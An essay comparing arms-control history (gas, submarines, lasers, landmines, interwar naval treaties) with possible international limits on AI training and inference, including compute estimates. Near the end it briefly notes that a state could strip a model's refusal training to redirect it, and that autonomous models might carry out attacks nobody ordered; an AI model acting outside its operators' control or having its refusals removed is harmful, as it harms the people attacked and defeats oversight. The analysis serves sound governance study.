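# Limits on making and limits on using: what arms control suggests for limits on AI training and inference

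## What do training and inference have to do with making and using weapons?

In arms control, states agree to limit their own weapons, usually in return for the same restraint from rivals. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) uses the term to cover agreements on the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. These activities form a sequence in which someone works out that a weapon is possible, designs it, tests it, builds it in numbers, stores it, places it where troops can fire it, and fires it. States have agreed to stop or slow down at nearly every one of these steps.

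Artificial intelligence has a shorter sequence than weapons do. A developer first trains a model, using a very large computation to produce it, and then runs the model to do work, which engineers call inference. A government that wants an international agreement on AI therefore has to consider whether to restrict training or inference. Arms control negotiators faced a similar choice between restricting the making of weapons and restricting their use. They chose differently for different weapons, with different results.

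### The life of a weapon

One treaty for each stage gives an idea of the range.

| Stage | Treaty | What it does at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Aims to stop the spread of the technology behind nuclear weapons |
| Development | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Bans the development of biological and toxin weapons |
| Testing | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
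| Production | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Bans the manufacture of chemical weapons |
| Stockpiling | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Bans stores of anti-personnel mines; members have given up or destroyed over 53 million |
| Deployment | Seabed Treaty (1971) | Bans the placing of nuclear weapons on the ocean floor |
| Use | Geneva Gas Protocol (1925) | Bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war |

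The first row is the loosest fit. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter 2023 article by Lamberth and Scharre, places the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the stage of technology development because the treaty tries to keep most countries from getting the means to make a bomb. It still leaves every member free to pursue nuclear power. The longer survey ends with a table of more than forty attempts at arms control, none of which is a ban on research as such. The agreements that European powers signed on gas, aircraft, submarines and exploding bullets between 1868 and 1936 restricted what armies and navies could build or how they could use it in war, but did not restrict chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

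The other rows overlap. The official title of the Biological Weapons Convention lists development, production and stockpiling, and the title of the Chemical Weapons Convention adds use. Some treaties cap quantities instead of banning weapons outright. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of warships, and New START limited US and Russian nuclear weapons and their launchers.

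A creation limit is a rule on developing, testing or producing a weapon. A holding limit caps how much of something a state may possess, whether deployed or stored. A deployment limit caps how much of what the state holds may be ready for use. A use limit governs what the state may do with it, however much of it exists.

The choice among these affects how closely the parties must be able to observe each other. States can develop chemical and nuclear weapons in secret, so the chemical convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty come with inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence services to monitor the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted the deployment of missile defences. The choice also determines when a rule comes under the most strain, which for a rule on use is during war. Lamberth and Scharre argue that the superpowers managed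 to make very complicated treaties work because only two parties had to agree and the rules limited development and production in peacetime.

### How developers make a model and run it

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network. It computes its output through a long chain of multiplications and additions that depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Many current models have billions or trillions of parameters, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Their values after training are called the model's weights, and they are stored in a file. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

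The network works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Pre-training comes first and is usually general. The developer runs a very large body of text through the network, which predicts each next token. After every batch, the developer shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Post-training is any later training of an existing model. It may be fine-tuning on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages change the weights, so both count as training. Inference leaves the weights unchanged. The operator supplies an input, and the model computes its output one token at a time, each from all the text so far.

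Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the same life cycle into two phases. Engineers design, train and enhance a model during development, and many copies of it can run at once during deployment. They add that enhancement, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, typically needs much less computation than pre-training.

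That last point no longer holds everywhere. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model that used 6,144 GPUs (the processors on which most AI runs) for 21.9 days of pre-training, then about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks of reinforcement learning. The second stage used a little over twice as much chip time as the first. Most of its chips were running the model rather than changing its weights, because reinforcement learning needs attempts to learn from, over 100 million in this case, and producing an attempt is inference. For every GPU that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generated attempts, so roughly 80 to 84 per cent of the chips in this stage were doing inference at any moment. A treaty could define training and inference clearly enough, but actual projects mix them.

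### The arithmetic

Engineers measure the size of a computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications. The speed of a chip or a cluster is then a number of FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Two rules of thumb, both from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), connect this measure to the size of a model. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

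- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- generation takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the two factors. Passing a token through the network (the "forward pass") takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which gives the factor of 2. Generation needs only this pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on every weight and on every intermediate result. Each of those two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4, for a total of 6. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, still uses the factor of 6. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for them N counts only the parameters used for that token, called active parameters.

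Take a model with 10¹¹ active parameters (100 billion) and a training set of 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens (15 trillion). Training it takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Now spend the same amount of computation on running the finished model. Each token costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the model generates

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 4.5 × 10¹³ tokens,

three times as much text as it trained on. The ratio does not depend on the example, because 6ND divided by 2N is 3D for a model of any size.

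If training took 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster must have sustained roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, it can generate about 5.8 million tokens a second. If each running copy produces 50 tokens a second, which is several times faster than a person reads, the cluster can run about 116,000 copies at once, around the clock. A copy here means one stream of output, and a single set of weights in memory can serve many streams. The number of copies again doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A developer who trains a model ten times larger on the same text in the same 90 days needs a cluster ten times faster, and that cluster can also run about 116,000 copies of the larger model.

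This calculation assumes that the chips do useful arithmetic at the same rate in training and inference. The rate is usually lower when they generate text, so the 116,000 is more likely too high than too low. In training, the cluster processes many tokens in parallel, and as many as 40 to 70 per cent of a GPU's arithmetic units contribute in each clock cycle, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. Generation has to go one token at a time. At each step the chip fetches the weights from memory again, and much of its arithmetic capacity stands idle while it waits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats generation as typically much slower than processing existing text. Training consists entirely of the faster kind of work, as does the part of inference that processes the user's input.

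Operators can recover some of this lost efficiency. They can serve many users in one batch, so that each fetch of the weights produces tokens for all of them. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the resulting trade-off between the cost of a token and the speed each user sees, both of which depend on the batch size and the number of GPUs. Operators can also store the weights at lower precision (quantization), or use a small model to draft several tokens for the large one to check together (speculative decoding). The gains vary from one installation to another. If generation were only a quarter as efficient as training, a pessimistic figure chosen for illustration, the cluster would still run 29,000 copies.

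Long inputs further reduce the number of copies, because they require computation that the 2N rule leaves out and that grows with the amount of text the model is processing. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a standard network with an internal width of 10,000 uses as much compute for this as for everything else once the text reaches about 120,000 tokens, roughly the length of a fair-sized book or a long session with a coding assistant. Even with all these corrections, a cluster that can train a model in three months can afterwards run tens of thousands of copies of it.

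### A shipyard is not a ship

The stages of AI training and inference match those of making and using weapons reasonably well at first. Training resembles development and production together, since the run that settles the model's design also produces the first finished copy, and anyone who has the file can make more at almost no cost. Possessing weights resembles having a stockpile. Testing is not a separate stage, because evaluators test a model by running it. Inference covers both deployment and use, so a limit on inference could be a limit on either. A cap on total inference would work like a deployment limit, while a ban on running models for some purpose, such as attacking computer networks, would be a use limit.

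The comparison first breaks down over equipment. A shipyard can build a battleship but can't do a battleship's job, whereas the cluster that trains a model can start running it the same day training ends. The builders of Beam used one standard rack design for training and for their core inference capacity. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) reports that the industry generally serves users on the same classes of chip it bought for training. The paper considers this practice a mistake and proposes separate hardware, so its claim that the practice is general carries some weight.

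Hardware made for inference converts less well to training. Groq, a chip company, makes custom hardware for inference. Sastry and colleagues expect smartphone chips to do a large amount of inference, but they do not expect such chips to suit training or even running the most powerful models, which requires fast connections between many processors. So some of the world's computing capacity can only run models, though the large clusters at the centre of any agreement can also train them.

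If an agreement stopped training but left the chips alone, each party could still use them to run the models it already had, at the scale of the example above. A cap on inference alone would free chips for training. In either case, the parties would need some way to tell whether a cluster was training models or running them, and a building full of GPUs looks much the same from outside whichever it is doing.

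### Making or running

Lamberth and Scharre favoured controls on training. They argued that control over computing power works best before a model exists, because running a model takes far less computation than training it. This holds for one user running one copy, but it is less convincing for all use combined. Sastry and colleagues reported a year later that most AI computation already went to inference, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also states that deployment "apparently" uses more computation than training for commercial frontier systems. By the rules of thumb, inference has used as much computation as training once the model has produced output three times the size of its training set, which would take the cluster in the example 90 days of full use.

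Sastry and colleagues nevertheless want controls on development, for reasons that do not depend on the totals. A single copy runs on so little hardware that regulators cannot expect to find every deployment, especially after the weights are stolen or publicly released. Some harms also do not depend on the scale of deployment. A model could cause such harm by designing a new pathogen just once, even inside the company that built it, before any outside customer had access. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on deployment as well, but consider them inadequate alone against the gravest risks.

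The counterargument is that training is no longer the only source of capability. A model often answers better when it generates more tokens first, trying out and checking lines of reasoning. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that ten times more pre-training and ten times more inference per answer may improve a system by similar amounts. Ten times more pre-training, divided in the standard way between a larger model and more text, multiplies the number of parameters by about three, so every later token costs about three times as much. Ten times more inference per answer requires no new training run, so a state that had accepted a cap on training could still improve its systems with the chips it already owned. It is uncertain how much capability a state could gain this way, but the more it could gain, the less useful a training cap would be.

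A limit on inference would be harder to administer than a limit on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the cloud companies that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests, so the same duties to identify customers and keep records could in principle cover both. But training customers are typically large, easy to identify and committed to a long job, whereas inference consists of a great many small requests, many of them from other programs. A regulator who monitored individual requests would also learn what private people ask.

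## Do agreements that ban only the use of a weapon hold?

The lightest limit on inference would be a use limit, which restricts neither training nor the total amount of inference. States have agreed to several use limits on weapons. Some have lasted for decades, while others collapsed within a year of a war starting. In the Second World War, the same governments kept one and broke another.

### The Geneva Protocol

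The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, bans its parties from using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar liquids, materials and devices in war, and from waging bacteriological warfare. The full text, in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, contains no clause on research, manufacture or storage, and no procedure for checking compliance.

The broad wording closed a gap left by a declaration of 1899, which had prohibited gas only in projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the declaration technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre point out. By 1918 gas had caused nearly 1.3 million military casualties.

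Diplomats did consider limits on the stages before use. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) reports that a commission of military officers advised the League of Nations in 1920 that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. A sub-committee at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 added that industry already used several of the war gases in large and growing amounts, so their manufacture could not be restricted. When the United States proposed an export ban at Geneva in 1925, other delegations objected that countries with a chemical industry could still make gas while the rest could no longer buy it. Nearly all the delegates thought a trade ban had little value unless states also gave up gas warfare. They agreed to ban use, and added bacteriological weapons to the ban at Poland's request.

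The Geneva Protocol binds its parties only towards each other. According to Zanders, this means that a party that suffers a gas attack may reply with gas, and that a party at war with an outsider has no obligation at all. In 1925 the outsiders included colonies and insurgent groups. Many governments spelled out both points in formal reservations when they ratified. ProCon's list of parties records such reservations for the Soviet Union in 1928 and Britain in 1930. The United States joined only in 1975 and kept the right to reply with chemical weapons but not biological ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concludes that these terms turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement.

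A promise not to strike first gives a state a reason to keep the weapon, because a country without gas cannot reply with it. States also had little idea what their neighbours held. In 1924 a League committee warned that a hostile country with a large chemical industry could do its research in secret, make gas in any of its chemical works and attack an unprepared population. The major powers therefore built up stocks and kept them close to the fighting. When more than 100 German bombers raided the Italian port of Bari in December 1943, they hit an American ship loaded with mustard gas bombs, which the Allies had brought there in case Germany used gas first. The gas killed more than 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians.

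### Why armies held back their gas

Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. But Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Japan used chemical and biological weapons against Chinese troops and civilians, but took care not to use them on American or British forces.

The law seems to explain little of this restraint. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Protocol, so it did not legally bind them. Winston Churchill told his chief military assistant that it was absurd to bring morality into the question, and compared changing attitudes to gas with changing skirt lengths. In a May 1942 broadcast, he threatened to use gas on German cities if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen* cites both remarks as evidence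 that deterrence kept British and German gas in storage.

The pattern of attacks fits that explanation. Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but, as Scharre and Lamberth note, never used it against a power that could retaliate in kind. They also cite a supporting study by the political scientist James Morrow, who examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that treaties often helped enemies settle on the same limits, but that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

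Gas may also have been less useful than its reputation suggests. ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay on a military history blog, argues that leading modern armies gave it up because it does not work well for them. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, gives Germany's reasons in more detail. German forces could not deliver many of their newest agents when war began, their early conventional attacks succeeded, and raw materials were running short. Fear of retaliation also influenced at least the armed forces, but Legro thinks the other reasons would have led Germany to give gas less priority even without it.

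Scharre and Lamberth reply that if states considered only military value, far more of them would use gas. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. American planners also took the weapon seriously late in World War II. Hoosier Scientist's *Whys and Hows of Chemical Warfare in WWII* quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that heavy losses in the war against Japan were weakening Americans' repugnance to gas.

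Deterrence and doubts about the military value of gas are hard to separate as explanations, because troops without masks usually belonged to armies without gas. Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers were easy targets for gas and could not retaliate with it. British and German soldiers had protection, and their governments had stockpiles. Both explanations therefore predict much the same attacks. Law probably did less than either, though "no gas" was a rule everyone could recognise and about as clear as a rule of war can be.

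Iraq violated the Protocol in the 1980s, when it attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas and nerve agents and bombed the town of Sardasht. Trench Art puts Iranian casualties from gas at 50,000, a rough figure from a popular article. United Nations specialists confirmed the use of chemical weapons as early as 1984, and in 1986 the Security Council named Iraq as the user but imposed no penalty. Iraq faced almost no consequences of any kind, even though the violation was public. Because Iraq had used gas first, the Protocol left Iran free to respond with gas, but Iran had no chemical arsenal when the attacks began, and nobody has proved that it ever used one.

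The Protocol still survived as a standard. It gave the UN Secretary-General a legal basis for a standing procedure, dating from 1987, to investigate alleged attacks. A conference in Paris in January 1989 reaffirmed its prohibitions, according to NTI. Zanders reports that most parties have since withdrawn their reservations because the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid the use of either "under any circumstances", including in reply to an attack.

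### Submarines

The rules on submarines concerned a weapon that navies valued much more. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 mainly limited the building of warships, but it also held submarines to the rules for surface ships. A protocol of 1936 kept this part in force after the rest of the treaty expired. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near enough. Germany accepted the protocol in 1936.

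A submarine depends on concealment, but to comply it had to surface, warn its target and wait alongside while the people got off. Even a lightly armed merchant ship could then sink it. Lamberth and Scharre note that Germany had tried to follow similar rules early in the First World War.

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's captain had acted against orders. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, and Germany gradually loosened its restrictions. By August 1940 Germany had declared it would sink ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States had entered the First World War partly because Germany sank ships without warning, but in December 1941 it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within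 hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Scharre and Lamberth blame the form of the rule. In their survey, complete bans on a weapon generally hold better than rules that allow it against some targets but not others. They suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked, but Britain had proposed one at the Washington conference, and France and other naval powers refused. States tend to accept a complete ban when they don't much want the weapon, so complete bans may succeed partly because they cover weapons of low value.

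Retaliation was also weaker at sea than with gas. The British navy had driven most German merchant ships off the oceans at the start of the war, so Britain had few to attack in return. The protection of merchant crews also depended on how their ships behaved. Once Britain had armed its merchant ships, a submarine captain could argue that they were no longer ordinary merchant ships, and each side could present its next step as a response to the other's.

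### Lasers that blind

A 1995 protocol bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and also bans their transfer to any other state or group. It does not forbid parties to develop, build or store them, and does not provide for inspections. Scharre and Lamberth consider it one of the most successful examples of arms control.

Armies gave up very little when they accepted the ban on lasers that blind permanently. They had not yet come to rely on these weapons, and they are still allowed to use lasers that blind an enemy temporarily, which have a similar effect on the battlefield. The ban's success is therefore weak evidence of how a use limit would fare if a party had much to gain by breaking it.

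The drafters did solve a problem that any rule on AI would also face. Military lasers that measure distance can also injure eyes, so a limit on power could have restricted useful equipment, and it would soon have become outdated. The drafters therefore defined the weapon by what it was designed to do.

### Landmines

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 instead bans every stage at once, prohibiting its members from using, developing, producing, acquiring, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines. They may keep only a small number to train people in detection and clearance, as Libnanews' *Anti-personnel mines* (2026) explains. Mines injured or killed about 25,000 people a year when the treaty came into force in 1999, and 3,300 in 2013, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026). Casualties have since risen. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees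 return to Syria* (2026) reports at least 6,929 from mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025.

The treaty has also lost members for the first time. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the country is at war at that point. Lithuania's took effect on 27 December 2025, and the last of the five left during 2026.

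Ukraine could not leave in this way because the treaty delays a withdrawal until the fighting ends. Instead, Ukraine announced on 18 July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty for the duration of the war. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said that his country could not accept conditions that did not restrict its enemy. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls such a suspension unlawful and considers Ukraine in violation. Human Rights Watch is not neutral, since it helped found the campaign for the ban, but the delay on withdrawal would make little sense if a member at war could suspend the treaty instead.

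The treaty still has 162 members. Lebanon joined in May 2026, during a conflict of its own, and its obligations began on 1 November.

An enemy outside the agreement thus put the same strain on a ban covering every stage as on a ban covering only use. The two bans differ in how quickly a departing state can act. The National reports that Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028 and that Poland wants to acquire almost 15 million, which is more than a quarter of all the mines that members have given up or destroyed. If the treaty had banned only use, these countries could have kept their old mines and laid them on the day they left. The delay is not always long, though. Ukraine has made mines on 3D printers and dropped them from drones while the treaty was in force for it.

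### Rules on what a model may do

A ban on use lasts best when the weapon has little military value, when others can see a violation, and when the victim can retaliate. These conditions are not equally important. The case of blinding lasers suggests that low military value can be almost enough by itself, while Iraq's gas attacks show that being able to see a violation does little to uphold a ban if nobody punishes the violator. Scharre and Lamberth review research on weapon bans by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

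AI's value to a state depends on how it is used. The United States and China have said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably give up little by accepting such a rule, since neither obviously wants to hand that decision to a machine, so the rule resembles the laser ban. A rule against running models to break into foreign computer networks would be closer to the submarine rules. Intelligence services already break into networks without AI, and a model that helps them break into more is useful in peacetime as well as in war.

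Negotiators would also have trouble defining what a ban covers. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is and most of its military uses are ordinary, such as predicting when a truck needs repair. The laser protocol's solution would not work well for AI either. An engineer can examine a laser and judge what it is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A model that finds a flaw in a program for the owner to repair can find the same flaw for an intruder. A rule would have to cover the act itself, and inspecting the model would not show whether anyone had committed it.

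Violations of a ban on using AI would often be hard to detect. Mustard gas leaves burns that a doctor can recognise, and investigators can test fragments of the bomb. But malicious code does not reliably show whether a person or a model wrote it. The best evidence would be the operator's records, which the suspected state may control. Lamberth and Scharre propose rules on features that outsiders can observe, such as a system's size, weight or payload. These rules could work for an armed drone, but a model in a data centre has no such features.

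A victim also could not retaliate with confidence. Iran knew who was dropping gas on it, but an intruder can route an attack on a network through computers in several other countries, so the victim might blame the wrong state or do nothing. To threaten retaliation in kind, a state would need a capable model of its own. Each party would therefore have a reason to keep training models, much as the powers of the 1930s had a reason to stockpile gas.

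Accidents would also strain such a ban. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities, until German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint soon collapsed. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules states can easily break by accident are hard to keep. Operators have imperfect control over models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, as governments do over their pilots. An attack that nobody ordered would look much the same to the victim as a deliberate one.

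A ban only on certain uses of AI would also give rivals very little warning of a violation, whereas preparing to use gas took time. In 1939 Germany had chemical agents that it could not yet deliver, and any army that wanted to use gas needed shells, aircraft and trained crews. A state that already runs a model for permitted work may need only to give it different instructions. It might also have to undo training that makes the model refuse, but that is a far smaller job than building a chemical arsenal.

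A ban on use is easier to enforce for AI than for gas in one respect. Outside users reach a served model through the company that runs it, and the company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. Artillery crews held their gas shells themselves, so they did not depend on an intermediary that could do the same. A government could therefore enforce a rule on use against most of the public, though with some loss of privacy for users. This offers little protection against the government itself, which can run its own models or order a company to help, or against a developer using internal models that outsiders cannot reach. The Geneva Protocol left a comparable gap, since it implicitly excludes civil wars, and Bashar al-Assad later gassed Syrians who had no means of retaliating. An agreement that covered only what states do to each other with AI would leave their own citizens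 similarly unprotected.

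## What did the naval treaties achieve by stopping construction?

After the First World War, the main naval powers tried to limit warship building. Treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and at London in 1930 and 1936 restricted the number and size of warships. They are the closest precedent for a pause in AI training because they included a halt in construction. Between the signing at Washington and the end of 1936, Britain started two battleships, and the United States and Japan started none.

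All three had been racing to build warships. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers (faster ships, usually with thinner armour), and Congress had approved the largest naval programme in American history. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that everyone stop building, and he named the ships each country should scrap. Governments short of money were willing to consider it. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw a military benefit in accepting a limit, because the Americans would have to accept one too and their fleet would be less of a threat.

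### The halt, the totals and the size limit

The treaties called battleships and battlecruisers "capital ships". The Washington treaty restricted them in three ways (reproduced in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

The halt stopped new construction for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, except for two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, available on NavWeaps, extended the halt to the end of 1936. France and Italy could still build the ships that the earlier treaty had let them start in 1927 and 1929, and both began new battleships in the early 1930s.

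The second restriction limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships. Once the halt ended, a country could replace a capital ship when it was 20 years old, provided the replacements stayed within the limit. Aircraft carriers had separate limits.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Completed ships to scrap | Unfinished or planned ships to give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
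| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 17 | 13 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 24 | 4 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 | 14 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | none at once | none |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | none at once | none |

The totals put Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese admirals thought they needed 70 per cent of American strength, not 60. Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, which would leave an advancing American fleet without well-equipped bases nearby.

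Under the third restriction, which was the same for every party, no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches in calibre. The tonnage was "standard displacement", the weight of the ship with crew, weapons and stores but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. Britain kept the *Hood*, a 41,200-ton battlecruiser, because it already existed. The limits also applied to ships that the parties' shipyards built for countries outside the treaty.

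The treaty had no inspectors. Each party sent the others the names, dates and dimensions of its replacement ships and relied on its own diplomats and intelligence to learn anything the others did not report.

### What the powers scrapped and saved

The scrapping tables in the British government's official copy, FCDO (1924), list the ships by name, including 51 completed ships, six of which could stay until new ones replaced them. Many were already out of date. Among them was the *Dreadnought*, the British ship that had started the battleship race in 1906.

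The unfinished ships were the larger sacrifice. The United States gave up 13, and Japan gave up six, plus eight more that it had planned but not begun. An August 1922 newspaper report in Papers Past put American spending on unfinished ships at $332 million, but it counted 15 ships, two more than the treaty's table.

The treaty required countries to scrap ships by sinking them, breaking them up or turning them into targets. Countries had six months to make most of the old ships useless for fighting by removing the guns, ammunition and other equipment, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, navies scrapped ships exactly as the treaty directed, and governments cut their naval budgets.

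The 1930 treaty removed nine more capital ships, five of them British, three American and one Japanese. President Herbert Hoover put their combined weight at about 230,000 tons. The 1922 tables had already scheduled all nine for scrapping by 1935, so the 1930 treaty only brought their scrapping forward by a few years. Extending the halt in construction had a larger effect, since the 1922 tables would have let Britain and the United States each start ten capital ships between 1931 and 1936.

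How much money the treaties saved depends on what would have been built without them. In April 1930, Hoover (1930), in *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, claimed savings of up to $1 billion for the United States over six years and perhaps $2.5 billion for the world. He was comparing the treaty with the much larger fleets that Britain had suggested at a failed conference in 1927. In July, when he asked the Senate to approve the treaty, Hoover (1930), in *Message Regarding London Naval Treaty*, compared it with American building plans and estimated savings of a little over $500 million in construction costs. He was promoting the treaty both times, but the July figure has the better baseline. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, historians now generally accept that the treaties reduced military spending.

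### Cruisers and carriers

The Washington treaty limited cruisers, the next class down, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build. Hughes had wanted to limit the totals for these ships too. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, recounts that Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and that the dispute became so heated that the negotiators dropped the limits on totals. They based the size limit on a class of large cruiser that Britain already had.

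Navies then built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history on the GlobalSecurity website, describes the limit as both an upper and a lower bound on later designs, because no navy wanted cruisers weaker than those its rivals could build. A race to build "treaty cruisers" replaced the race to build battleships. Hoover conceded in 1930 that there had been competition "in all craft except battleships".

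The powers tried to close this gap at Geneva in 1927 and failed, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about the size, guns and number of cruisers. Relations between the two countries were at their worst just after that conference, according to Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis on naval limitation. In 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept them. The United States could have 18 cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Some of the totals left room to grow. By Hoover's own figures, the American cruiser programme rose from 300,000 to 320,000 tons.

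Navies built ships just below each new threshold. The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship above 10,000 tons, so in 1929 Japan started building a smaller carrier, the *Ryūjō*, which it did not expect to count. The 1930 treaty changed the definition to cover carriers of any size. It also exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, and Japan loaded so many weapons onto torpedo boats below that weight that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934.

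Each country could save money by converting two of the capital ships it had agreed to give up into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, within its limit on total carrier tonnage. The United States converted the unfinished *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. The conversions broke no rule, but through them the halt on capital ships moved hulls and shipyard work into carriers. The delegates had classed all existing carriers as experimental. Twenty years later, carriers had displaced battleships as the most important warships, and the *Akagi* and *Kaga* took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

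### Rebuilt ships and false tonnages

Navies could also improve the battleships they had kept. The Washington treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to each ship, about a tenth of the weight of a typical American battleship, but only to protect it against aircraft and submarines. They could thicken the decks or add a bulge to the hull to absorb torpedo explosions, but they could not change the side armour or the size, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. France and Italy, whose ships were older, had more freedom.

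Italy used this freedom to rebuild two First World War battleships, the *Conte di Cavour* and the *Giulio Cesare*, between 1933 and 1937. It gave them new engines and larger guns, and raised their speed from about 21 knots to about 27. The 1936 treaty dropped the 3,000-ton allowance. It instead required each party to report important alterations every year, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

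Other navies stretched the rules on weight or broke them. The American navy claimed the 3,000-ton allowance for the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* although they were not yet finished, and ended up with carriers of about 36,000 tons. Italy declared that its cruiser *Gorizia* displaced 10,000 tons, but she actually displaced about 11,500. After an explosion damaged her in 1936, she went to Gibraltar for repairs, where the British had a chance to see that she was too heavy. Without that accident, a foreign navy would have had few ways to measure her.

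### How the limits ended

Japanese support for the treaties weakened well before they expired. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi pushed the 1930 treaty through over the objections of the navy's chief of staff, who considered the cruiser ratio a humiliation. Six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died after months of illness. Opponents of the treaties gradually took over the navy's senior posts.

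On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. In its note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan demanded an end to the ratio system. It wanted a "common upper limit", the same maximum fleet for all three powers. An American statement reproduced by ibiblio objected that countries differed in vulnerability, so equal fleets would make Japan the stronger power in practice. Japan walked out of the second London conference on 15 January 1936, and the Washington treaty and most of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of that year. By then, saving money had become a weaker reason for restraint because many governments had come to see spending on warships as a way out of the Depression.

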